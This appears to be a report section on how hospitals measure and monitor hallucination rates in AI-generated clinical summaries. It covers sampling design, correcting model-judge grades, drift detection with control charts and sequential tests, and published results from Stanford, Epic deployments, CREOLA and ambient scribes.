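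The same grouping makes red-teaming more efficient. When one summary tool fails a test, the team can try an equivalent case on every other tool that summarises with the same model. Kellogg and colleagues recommend keeping example inputs for all tools for this purpose. If only one tool fails, the fault probably lies in its prompt or search software, and fixing the shared model would be wasted effort.

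The proposal is plausible, but Kellogg and colleagues offer no results from a hospital that has tried it. They acknowledge that their list of capabilities is incomplete and that people cannot check every measure by hand. They suggest that model judges screen the outputs and people review the flagged cases, but this would leave the hospital exposed to errors the judges miss. They also expect the riskiest tools, such as one that recommends treatment without a doctor's review, to need individual monitoring. Grouping works only for tools the hospital knows about, and staff can easily set up their own without reporting them.

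## How is a hallucination rate measured on live traffic, and a change noticed?

To measure how often a system hallucinates in real use, a hospital has to review a sample of the system's real outputs and count the errors. How the hospital picks that sample affects what it can conclude from the count.

### Choosing which outputs to review

In a random sample, every output has the same chance of review, so the hallucination rate in the sample estimates the overall rate. If 8 of 400 randomly chosen summaries contain a hallucination, the estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 4%. But those 400 summaries may include only a handful for a group such as chemotherapy patients, which is too few to judge how the system handles them.

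Stratified sampling divides the outputs into groups by risk and samples each group separately. Suppose one in ten of a hospital's summaries is for a patient who takes many drugs. Reviewers check 200 of these and find errors in 16 (8%), then check 200 of the others and find errors in 2 (1%). The overall rate weights each group by its share of all summaries:

0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.7%

Pooling the 18 errors in 400 sampled summaries would give a rate of 4.5%, which is far too high because high-risk patients make up half the sample but only a tenth of all summaries.

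A third option is to review only outputs that a checker or a user has flagged. This finds many errors per hour of work and shows what share of the flags are correct. It cannot give the overall rate, because nobody reviews the unflagged outputs. OpenAI's system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports performance in cases flagged by users, a measure with the same limitation.

Drug regulators have the same difficulty with voluntary reports of side effects from doctors and patients. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using these reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Unlike regulators, a hospital can easily fix the problem by also reviewing a random sample of the unflagged outputs. It then has a stratified sample with two groups, flagged and unflagged, which it can weight as above.

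### Why claims in one summary are not independent

Errors tend to cluster in the same outputs. If the software retrieves the wrong patient's notes, most of the claims in that summary will be wrong, and one invented detail often leads to another. A hospital therefore learns less about its error rate from checking 28 claims in one summary than from checking one claim in each of 28 summaries.

A standard formula for the effective number of independent claims is

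effective number = total claims ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of claims per summary and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same summary. With 100 summaries of 28 claims each and a correlation of 0.1, the 2,800 claims are worth only about 760 independent ones. A confidence interval that ignored this would be about half as wide as it should be. The simplest solution is to treat each output as one unit. Several summaries of the same patient's record can share errors too, so a careful reviewer would group those as well.

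The choice of unit can also change which model looks better. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives two rates for several older models:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

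o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o per claim but slightly worse per response. GPT-4o's responses averaged about eight claims, so if its errors were independent, about 66% of responses would contain at least one error. The reported 20.6% is much lower, partly because it counts only major errors and probably also because errors cluster. The chart does not separate the two effects.

### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

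People can review only a small share of outputs, so a hospital may prefer to run an automatic checker on all of them. The share that the checker flags is not the hallucination rate, but a hospital that knows the checker's sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) can correct for missed errors and false alarms. Let q be the flagged share and p the true rate. Flags come either from real errors that the checker catches or from sound outputs that it wrongly flags:

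q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose the checker flags 8% of outputs, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. The true rate is then 0.03 ÷ 0.75 = 4%, half the flagged share. For 10,000 outputs, the counts are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with a hallucination | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Sound outputs | 480 | 9,120 | 9,600 |
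| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

Only 320 of the 800 flags (40%) are correct. With this checker, the flagged share overstates the true hallucination rate when that rate is below 20% and understates it when it is above 20%.

Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for disease screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and add a confidence interval. The interval has to allow for uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity, which the hospital can only estimate by having people label some outputs. In this report's notation, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

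[q(1 − q)/n + p² × Se(1 − Se)/a + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/b] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

where n is the number of outputs checked by software, a the number of labelled outputs with a hallucination, and b the number of labelled sound ones.

If the hospital knew the checker's accuracy exactly, the 95% interval around the 4% estimate would be about 3.3% to 4.7%. If it had estimated the accuracy from 100 faulty and 100 sound outputs, the interval would be 0% to about 9.5%, which is too wide to be much use. Nearly all of the extra width comes from uncertainty about specificity, which is estimated from the sound outputs. If specificity were 93% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would fall from 4% to 1.4%, and at 97% it would rise to 6.5%. Most of the labelling should therefore go to sound outputs. Labelling 1,000 of them, along with the 100 faulty ones, gives an interval of about 2.1% to 5.9%.

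Sensitivity is also easy to overestimate. If the hospital collects its 100 faulty outputs from those the checker flagged, the checker will appear to catch every error. Finding 100 by random review requires reading about 2,500 outputs at a 4% error rate. Planting errors in sound summaries is quicker, but planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones.

Because labelling is so laborious, the hospital might do better to skip the checker and count errors directly. If people reviewed 1,100 random outputs and found errors in 4%, the interval would be about 2.8% to 5.2%, narrower than the corrected interval for the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they tested seven judge models on a public set of human preferences between chatbot answers. None was accurate enough to improve on a direct count using the same human labels, although a judge was accurate enough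 on a second, easier benchmark.

It is possible to get some benefit from both. In a method called PPI++, people review a random sample and the hospital adjusts their count using the checker:

estimate = error rate found by people + λ × (flagged share of all outputs − flagged share of the sample)

If the checker flags 9% of the sample but only 8% of all outputs, the sample probably contains slightly too many errors, so the estimate is lowered. The size of the adjustment is the one-point gap multiplied by a weight λ, which depends on how good the checker is. Here λ is about 0.39, so the estimate falls from 4% to 3.6%. The adjustment improves the estimate about as much as 40% more human review would. With a poor checker, λ shrinks towards zero, so the adjustment does little harm.

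### Recalibrating after an update

A checker's sensitivity and specificity can change when the model it checks changes. Suppose an update makes the errors subtler, and sensitivity falls from 80% to 40% while the true rate stays at 4%. The flagged share drops from 8% to 6.4%. Using the old sensitivity, the hospital would calculate a rate of 1.9% and conclude that the update had halved the number of errors.

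In a real example from *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions. When Fiedler corrected one judge's grades using the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, the estimate put Gemma 33 points behind Qwen, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at about 15 points, roughly three times its true size.

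Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when the judge is poor or its accuracy differs between models. Lee and colleagues warn that PPI++ can give wrong estimates if the labelled sample comes from a period with a different error rate. Reviewers can avoid both problems by labelling a fresh random sample for each period and each new model, though this takes more of their time.

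### What a sample with no errors can show

If reviewers find no errors in n random outputs, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 3/n. This "rule of three" works because, at a true error rate of 3/n, there would be only about a 5% chance of drawing n outputs without an error. After 300 error-free summaries, for example, a hospital can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. After 20, the upper bound is about 15% because the sample is so small, not because the error rate is estimated to be that high.

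The rule also assumes that reviewers would have noticed any error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes this point about drug trials, where a report of "zero events" means little unless the reader knows how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, the bound doubles to 6/n.

These limits matter for Pieces Technologies, whose software writes summaries for hospital staff. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company had advertised rates of under 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and under one in 100,000 for "severe" ones, which are the same figure. To support it by direct counting, reviewers would need to check about 300,000 random outputs without finding a severe error. At five minutes each, that would take one person 25,000 hours, or more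 than 12 years of full-time work. If reviewers found one severe error, they would need to check about 474,000 outputs in total.

Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had plenty of outputs to check, but summaries that nobody reviewed cannot count as free of errors. The unit of the advertised rate also matters. If it was per claim and a summary had 28 claims, one severe error per 100,000 claims would mean a severe error in about one of every 3,600 summaries.

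The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated Pieces and announced a settlement on 18 September 2024. His office's press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (2024), calls the advertised figures "likely inaccurate" but does not give a corrected rate. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product. Pieces denied wrongdoing and said that it had represented its hallucination rate accurately and that the press release misrepresented the agreement. The company paid no financial penalty.

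The settlement terms address the problem of undefined rates. For five years, Pieces must either define any accuracy metric it advertises and disclose how it calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim (WilmerHale, *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, 2024). The public documents do not establish whether the rate was wrong, but a hospital could reasonably ask any supplier for the same information.

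*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) offers a way to estimate very low rates without reviewing hundreds of thousands of outputs. It measures how likely a model is to produce an unwanted output for each query in a test set, then extrapolates from the worst queries to a much larger number of users. This may be the only practical approach for rates as low as the one Pieces advertised. But the forecasts have no uncertainty estimates, and they depend on the test set containing the right kind of difficult query. A supplier could use them to decide where to look for hallucinations, but they are weak support for an advertised rate.

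### Noticing a change

Drift, a change in the system or its error rate over time, can be too gradual to notice in daily use. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a study in which GPT-4 answered a radiology exam twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of those differences may have been random, and a monitoring method has to separate real change from random variation.

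Doing so takes a surprisingly large number of reviewed outputs when errors are rare. Suppose a hospital compares two periods using a standard two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real increase. The number of outputs it must review in each period is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

| Change in error rate | Outputs to review in each period |
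|---|---|
| 2% to 3% | about 3,800 |
| 2% to 4% | about 1,140 |
| 2% to 10% | about 130 |

A hospital that reviews 50 summaries a month would need more than six years of reviews in each of the two periods it compares to detect a rise in the hallucination rate from 2% to 3%. If it compared one month with another, it could reliably detect only a rise from 2% to about 18%.

A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, plots the error rate for each period against a fixed limit. Suppose a hospital's AI system has a long-run error rate of 2% and the hospital reviews 500 outputs a week, so it expects 10 errors. A common limit is three standard deviations above the average, so 20 or more errors would raise an alarm. False alarms would occur about once in six years. But if the true rate rose to 3%, each week would have only about a 12% chance of reaching 20 errors, so the alarm would take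 about eight weeks on average.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, finds small, lasting changes faster because it adds up the evidence from several weeks. The hospital adds each week's errors to a running total and subtracts 12.5, which is halfway between the 10 errors expected at a 2% error rate and the 15 expected at 3%. If the total falls below zero, it resets to zero. An alarm sounds when the total passes 10.

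| Week | Errors | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 13 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 17 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 15 | 12.5 (alarm) |

None of these weeks would have triggered an alarm on the ordinary control chart. This CUSUM has roughly the same rate of false alarms but would detect a rise to 3% in about five weeks instead of eight.

Alarm settings may not carry over from one model to another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned CUSUM rules on GPT-4o-mini to detect drift during long conversations, then applied them unchanged to two other models. The rules caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other, partly because the monitor could not raise an alarm until several turns after the first change. A simpler threshold rule caught more of the drift but also raised false alarms in a quarter to a half of the conversations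 that had not drifted.

### Checking the data every day

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if the hospital runs it once, at a time fixed in advance. Rerunning it whenever new data arrive creates many more chances for a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a common version of this practice, in which the gap between a model judge and human labels is rechecked after every observation. This method raised a false alarm in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

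Sequential tests allow a hospital to look as often as it likes. One of them keeps a score that starts at 1. For each reviewed output with an error, the hospital multiplies the score by 1.5 (that is, 3% ÷ 2%), and for each sound output it multiplies by about 0.99 (97% ÷ 98%). If the true rate is 2%, the expected multiplier is exactly 1:

0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × (0.97 ÷ 0.98) = 1

The score therefore does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. If the rate is 3% from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 1,400 outputs on average. This is fewer than 3,800 partly because the test treats the 2% baseline as known, so the hospital does not have to measure it again.

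The guarantee can delay detection. During a long period without drift, the score usually shrinks, typically to about 0.14 after 1,000 outputs, and when errors later rise, it must first recover from that low value. A CUSUM avoids this delay by resetting to zero whenever it would fall below zero, but it will eventually raise a false alarm.

Xie (2026) adds in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that successive outputs from a deployed system are often related, because users respond to earlier answers and several answers may draw on the same documents. The simple calculations above assume independence, so they are likely to produce more false alarms than planned if errors come in bursts. Xie suggests that an alarm could lead to a human review or the suspension of a feature, and warns that earlier reliability estimates may no longer hold after a change.

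### Has the system changed, or the judge?

When a model judge counts hallucinations, an update to the judge by its supplier can trigger an alarm even if the hallucination rate hasn't changed. Li's solution is to have the judge regularly regrade a fixed set of human-labelled outputs, called anchors. Because the anchors never change, any shift in their grades must come from a change in the judge.

Li tested this with two real changes to a judge. Replacing one Gemini model with another set off the anchor alarm in all 60 runs, and the method never attributed the change to the system being monitored. A stricter grading prompt was harder to diagnose because it made the system look worse at the same time, but the method identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

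Anchors cannot reveal every problem with a judge. If a hospital updates its summary model, the judge may be worse at spotting the new model's errors, as in Fiedler's biology example. Its grades on the old anchors would not change, so the hospital would still need people to label some new outputs.

Pooled data, such as error counts combined across several tools, can hide a local problem. In one of Li's experiments, quality fell slightly on a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, but separate monitors for each topic could. A hospital that monitors 20 departments separately needs a stricter alarm threshold for each, or false alarms will become common.

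### The case for formal tests

Hospitals often check their AI systems only occasionally and by hand. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that this is too haphazard, because patients may already have been harmed by the time a doctor notices a decline in performance. They cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

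Dolin and colleagues propose two stages of testing. The first compares the data from before and after deployment, for example to see whether patients are now older or whether doctors have begun to diagnose a disease differently. If something has changed, the second stage tests whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerance, τ, that the hospital chose in advance. For hallucinations, the hypothesis to reject would be

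new error rate − old error rate ≤ τ

The tolerance is useful because, with enough data, even a harmless rise from 2.0% to 2.1% would be statistically significant. Writing the tolerance down before the test also makes a bad result harder to explain away. If the test then finds a drop in performance larger than the tolerance, the hospital looks for which groups of patients are most affected.

Part of the first stage needs no human labels, so a hospital whose system writes summaries could test every week whether records have become longer or more notes arrive as scans. But such a change may not cause more hallucinations, and a model update can cause more even when the records stay the same. If the hospital ran the second stage only after an alarm from the first, it would miss increases caused by a model update, so it should also test the error rate on a schedule.

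Dolin and colleagues deliberately exclude generative models and discuss only predictive ones, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of disease. For many predictions, the record eventually shows whether the patient fell ill, but a hallucinated sentence usually stays unlabelled until a person checks it. The argument for choosing a test and a tolerance in advance applies just as well to hallucinations. But the shortage of labels is probably worse for hallucinations, and Dolin and colleagues consider it an open problem even for predictive models.

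### Why operational records can mislead

Records that hospitals already have, such as incident reports and doctors' edits to drafts, may not be a substitute for sampling. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, warn that data collected for monitoring or compliance may not support comparisons between systems. Their main example is self-driving cars. California required companies to report how often a test car's automated system disengaged. The companies tested on different roads and reported in different ways, and the state did not intend the reports for comparing them, though readers could easily mistake the results for a safety ranking.

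Lin and colleagues describe four ways in which such data can fail to match a claim, and all of them could arise in a hospital. The record may measure something else, as when doctors edit a draft for style. It may lack a denominator. A hospital with 30 reported errors looks worse than one with 10, but it has half the rate if it produced 30,000 summaries and the other produced 5,000. The two hospitals may also treat different kinds of patients, or they may capture errors differently. A hospital that adds a one-click reporting button will probably see its error count rise even if the system hasn't changed.

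Better records solve only part of the measurement problem. Lin and colleagues cite an analysis that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars with a benchmark for human drivers. Having the mileage made the comparison much stronger than a raw count of crashes, but it still depended on matching the roads and conditions, and on data from Waymo itself. A hospital that uses its supplier's error counts also relies on data from the company it is evaluating. It can test those counts by drawing its own random sample of outputs and having people check them against the patients' records.

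## What have hospitals found when they measured systems in use?

Hospitals have published few hallucination counts from AI systems in daily use. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) point out in *From authoring to editing* that error rates for ambient scribes, which draft a doctor's note from a recording of the consultation, come largely from validation studies instead of real deployments. The published counts range from 2% of summaries at one hospital to about 12% of the individual facts in summaries at another group, and much of the difference may come from differences in counting methods.

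### ChatEHR at Stanford

ChatEHR lets clinicians at Stanford's hospitals ask a language model questions about a patient, with the patient's record included in the model's input. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes its first months. Stanford opened the chat tool to about 7,000 clinicians on 9 September 2025, and 1,075 of them completed a training video and became regular users. The platform also runs seven "automations", fixed tasks such as searching records for patients who might be suitable for hospice care.

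One of the three things Stanford monitors is system integrity, or whether the software works at all. Engineers log response times, errors and timeouts. They also periodically extract some test patients' records again and compare them with the stored copies. A mismatch could mean that the platform has stopped receiving a type of note, which no check of the model itself would catch.

Performance means whether the output is right. When an automation suggests a patient for hospice care, clinicians can agree or disagree on the spot, and 81% of their responses were positive. A low figure can be acceptable if an automation is designed to flag many patients. The one that looks for infections after surgery is designed this way, and its target is for reviewers to confirm only 10% of the patients it flags.

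Impact is whether a tool's output changes anything. Even a tool that runs perfectly and is accurate has no impact if nobody acts on its output. Of the patients whom ChatEHR flagged for hospice care and a clinician confirmed as suitable, 20% were referred.

Each automation has a reference test, a set of real records with answers that clinicians have checked. Stanford reruns the test whenever a supplier updates or retires the underlying model, and uses the scores to decide whether to switch models. Clinicians' verdicts from daily use are also added to the test set.

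A reference test works only if the task is known in advance, but users can ask the chat tool anything. Shah and colleagues sorted users' requests into 849 kinds of medical task. Stanford therefore samples real conversations with the tool.

### What the 10% sample found

The sample covered 10% of conversations between 9 September and 1 December 2025 and contained 2,387 answers, 719 of them summaries. Software found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. Of these, 0.73 were absent from the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Shah and colleagues call the absent claims "hallucinations" and the contradictions "inaccuracies".

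Half of the summaries had no more than one unsupported claim. If the errors had been spread at random, only about a third would have had so few. The errors must therefore be concentrated in some of the summaries, and it would be useful to know what those have in common. Extrapolating from the sample to all conversations in the period gives more than 16,000 unsupported claims in about 7,000 summaries.

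Shah and colleagues describe the typical errors from an earlier pilot, in July 2025. The model put events in the wrong order, confused numbers such as laboratory values, and attributed actions to the wrong person. It also misread the overall plan of care, for example by mistaking an investigation of the lungs for one of the heart. Like the errors in Duke's Scout, most of these misstated things that were in the record. They happened even though ChatEHR's standing instructions tell the model to use only facts from the patient's notes and not to make anything up.

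The rate of unsupported claims seems slightly lower after launch than in the pilot, which found 2.49 per summary in 447 summaries, but the difference could be due to chance. If errors were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eleven, and because errors cluster, it would do so more often. The users also changed, from about 150 volunteers to more than a thousand clinicians.

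### How much to trust the 2.33

Stanford's detector adapts VeriFact, the checker described earlier. It splits a summary into 500-character pieces and, for each piece, retrieves up to 200 similar pieces of the patient's record. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judges whether the record supports every clinically relevant fact in the piece. If any fact is unsupported, the model explains why in one or two sentences, and a second prompt sorts the problems in those explanations into hallucinations and inaccuracies.

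This procedure could undercount or overcount errors. The judge has only two sentences in which to list them, so it may report fewer than five in a piece that contains five. The instructions also treat a fact as unsupported if a reader could infer it only with outside knowledge, so the judge may flag sound medical inferences. VeriFact's good agreement with clinicians does not establish that this procedure is accurate, because that version checked different units with a different judge model on another hospital's records. Shah and colleagues report no new comparison with clinicians. The figure is probably more useful for comparing one month with the next, using the same judge, than as an absolute error rate.

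The second prompt also rates the worst harm that the unedited summary could cause, from 1 (no harm) to 5 (death). The paper does not report these ratings, so a reader cannot tell how many of the 2.33 unsupported claims could cause harm.

The figure also does not cover the other 1,668 answers in the sample, many of which responded to a direct question, such as whether the patient had recently had chemotherapy. The division between summaries and other answers is itself uncertain, because software sorted the requests by type, and two clinicians who reviewed 100 of its labels agreed with 69.5% on average. User feedback cannot replace the missing measurements, because only about 5% of users give any.

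### Who acts on a bad number?

A measured rate protects patients only if someone acts on it. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford's monitoring framework, which requires a plan for each system stating which metrics to measure, when to review them, who must act when they change, and what that person should do. The table below shows how such a plan might look for a summary tool, using made-up thresholds and job titles.

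| Metric | Review | Who acts | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed requests | Daily | Engineer on call | Above 2%, fix the fault or switch the tool off |
| Unsupported claims per summary | Monthly, and after any model change | Lead physician | Above 3, read the 50 worst summaries and consider restoring the old model |
| Share of summaries that anyone opens | Every three months | Head of the department | Below 10%, retire the tool |

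Shah and colleagues do not say what level of unsupported claims would require Stanford to intervene. That threshold is hard to choose without harm ratings, but the case for setting one in advance applies here too. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge other obstacles, including what monitoring would cost poorer hospitals and disagreements within large organisations about what counts as success.

*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool at a group of hospitals in Taiwan. During early testing, its developers noticed that it sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the patient's record. They tightened the prompt and required nurses to confirm each note, but still judged the remaining risk unacceptable. They therefore stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly. They continued to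 use it to summarize X-ray and examination reports, where it seemed more reliable.

### Epic's summary tool in seven hospitals

Many hospitals buy their summary tools instead of building them. AMIA's *From Flood to Focus* (2026) describes how Inova, a US health system, uses Epic's Inpatient Insights to condense notes and laboratory results. In a 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic's tool in another system, which has seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports their main results.

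The tool produced 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters. The researchers built a detector that splits each summary into "atomic content units", short statements similar to VeriFact's atomic claims. They developed it on 30 summaries, validated it on another 5, and ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units, or about seven per summary.

The five validation summaries contained 295 units, and the detector agreed with physicians on all but nine of them (96.95%). That 3% disagreement rate is a quarter of the 12% error rate the detector measured. Assuming it erred equally often elsewhere, the true error rate would be about 8.7% if all nine disagreements were false alarms and about 14.8% if all nine were missed errors.

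Nine disagreements are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if the 295 units were independent, the real disagreement rate could plausibly be as high as 5.7%, which would widen the range to roughly 6% to 17.5%. Units from the same five summaries are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger still. Having physicians label units from another 50 summaries would have reduced the uncertainty a lot.

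Yesil Science describes nearly one in eight facts as fabricated, which overstates the findings. A detector might flag an invented operation or a real operation with the wrong date. If Epic's tool resembles ChatEHR, a good share of the flags will be for errors like the wrong date.

The tool used an average of only 5.8% of each patient's available notes. This may partly reflect the limits of earlier tools. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an earlier Epic tool that summarized a subset of notes and had a limit of 8,192 tokens for input and output together. Using few notes creates an obvious risk of omissions, which the 11.79% does not include. But hospital notes often repeat one another, so a summary based on few of them isn't necessarily bad.

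The researchers also compared 385 pairs of summaries, each consisting of an earlier version and a later one generated by the tool. Only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. Some differences may be harmless, and some may reflect notes added between the two versions. A reviewer monitoring the tool therefore has to examine the exact version the doctor saw, because a new one will often differ.

### CREOLA and the 1.47% rate

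Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. The lowest figure comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), who tested GPT-4 on transcripts of mock consultations in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. It does not describe a system in use, although people often cite it as a benchmark. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, whose product drafts clinical notes.

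The study's strength is its manual checking. Fifty doctors marked errors on a platform called CREOLA, with two doctors checking each note. They compared every sentence of the note with the transcript to find hallucinations, then every sentence of the transcript with the note to find omissions. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was classed as "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

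| | Sentences affected | Rate | Per note | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 of 12,999 in the notes | 1.47% | 0.42 | 84 (44%) |
| Omissions | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts | 3.45% | 3.8 | 286 (17%) |

The two rates have different denominators, so comparing them directly is misleading. The average note had nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, although the rates make omissions look only a little over twice as common. A hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, as Asgari and colleagues stress, but major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

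The researchers then estimated the risk of major errors using a method common among medical device makers. They rated the possible harm on a five-level scale from minor to catastrophic, based on how badly it could injure someone and how many patients it could affect. They then combined that rating with the likelihood of the error. This takes more work than counting sentences, but it helps a hospital decide which kinds of error to fix first. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan section of the note, which lists the next steps for colleagues and patients.

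The 1.47% is also an average over 18 experiments with very different results. In one, the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list, which produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes. Another experiment, with a fixed output format and detailed style rules, produced 3. In a further experiment, clinicians wrote the notes themselves and also made errors, with slightly more hallucinations than the model but fewer omissions.

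A Japanese hospital later applied the method to its own AI-drafted summaries for rehabilitation patients. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* urges caution in comparing its results with the 1.47%, because the language, document type and AI system differed.

### Discharge summaries rated for harm

Stanford ran a separate pilot in which physicians judged how much harm each draft could do. Each night, a tool called MedAgentBrief drafted a summary of each patient's stay, which it emailed to the physician in the morning. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* reports that 11 physicians used it on a 24-bed unit for ten weeks from August 2025.

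Physicians gave feedback on 100 summaries. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. They rated 88 as having no potential for harm even if nobody edited them, one as likely to cause moderate harm, and none as likely to cause severe harm.

The worst-rated summary correctly stated that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but it left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the oral drug to prevent a different problem. A reader could have concluded that the original infection still needed treatment. Independent reviewers later decided that the summary posed no risk, so even trained people can disagree about the harm in a single case.

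Many of the omissions involved events after the overnight draft or results stored outside the clinical notes, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service. Running the model later or giving it more data sources might fix these omissions, but a better model would not, because the information was missing from its input.

These results are reassuring, but the sample was small and not random. Of the 100 summaries, 88 came from the 219 that physicians had used and only 12 from the 165 they had not. If physicians tended to reject poor drafts, the feedback mostly missed them. With 2 hallucinations in 100 summaries, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, even before allowing for errors that busy physicians overlooked.

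Stanford switched MedAgentBrief off in April 2026, shortly before introducing a similar tool from the supplier of its health record system. The pilot's error rates do not apply to the replacement, and the researchers plan to build a system for evaluating suppliers' tools.

Duke's health system reports a quality score instead of an error rate. One of its tools writes a note about patients' social needs when they leave hospital, and had covered 13,491 hospitalizations when Duke's innovation institute, DIHI (2026), reported on it in July 2026. Clinicians' scores averaged above 4.75 out of 5, but an average that high can hide very poor notes. If 6% of notes scored 1 and the rest scored 5, the average would still be 4.76.

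### Ambient scribes

*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals using Epic's record system had adopted an ambient scribe. The software transcribes a recorded conversation between clinician and patient, then writes a note from the transcript, so errors can enter at either step.

A cardiology clinic describes errors of both kinds in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*. The clinic's scribe, working in Dutch, transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as "plantenzorg" (plant care) and the heart drug nebivolol as a statement that the patient was having no fun. Another draft included "Advice: continue chemotherapy", although the patient had only described past cancer treatment. A heart specialist would probably notice all three errors, but a plausible wrong dose would be harder to spot.

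The most detailed recent error data come from the University of California, Davis, where 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports the physicians' ratings of 356 of those notes. Each physician scored errors by the risk they would pose if nobody corrected them, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

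| Type of error | Notes affected | Notes with an error rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real remark included or attributed wrongly | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Physicians gave a 4 to a draft that told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, though nobody had proposed it, and to another that wrongly said a patient had diabetes. They gave a 2 to a draft that listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's own, which arguably deserved a higher score. Of the rated notes, 19 (5.3%) had at least one error rated 4 or 5. If these notes were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained such an error.

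About 22% of the hallucinations were serious by this measure, compared with 11% of the omissions. The numbers are small but consistent with CREOLA's finding that invented statements are more dangerous on average than missing ones.

Physicians took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the survey, so a hospital could repeat it every few months. However, it relied on volunteers, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes they were asked to rate. They also judged drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and a physician who has forgotten a remark cannot notice that the scribe left it out. Comparing the notes with recordings would fix this problem but would cost much more.

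Other hospitals have published less. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians audited a random sample of their own notes and considered the scribe safe as long as someone reviewed each note before submitting it. According to the study, suppliers keep their models secret, so a hospital can judge a scribe only by its output.

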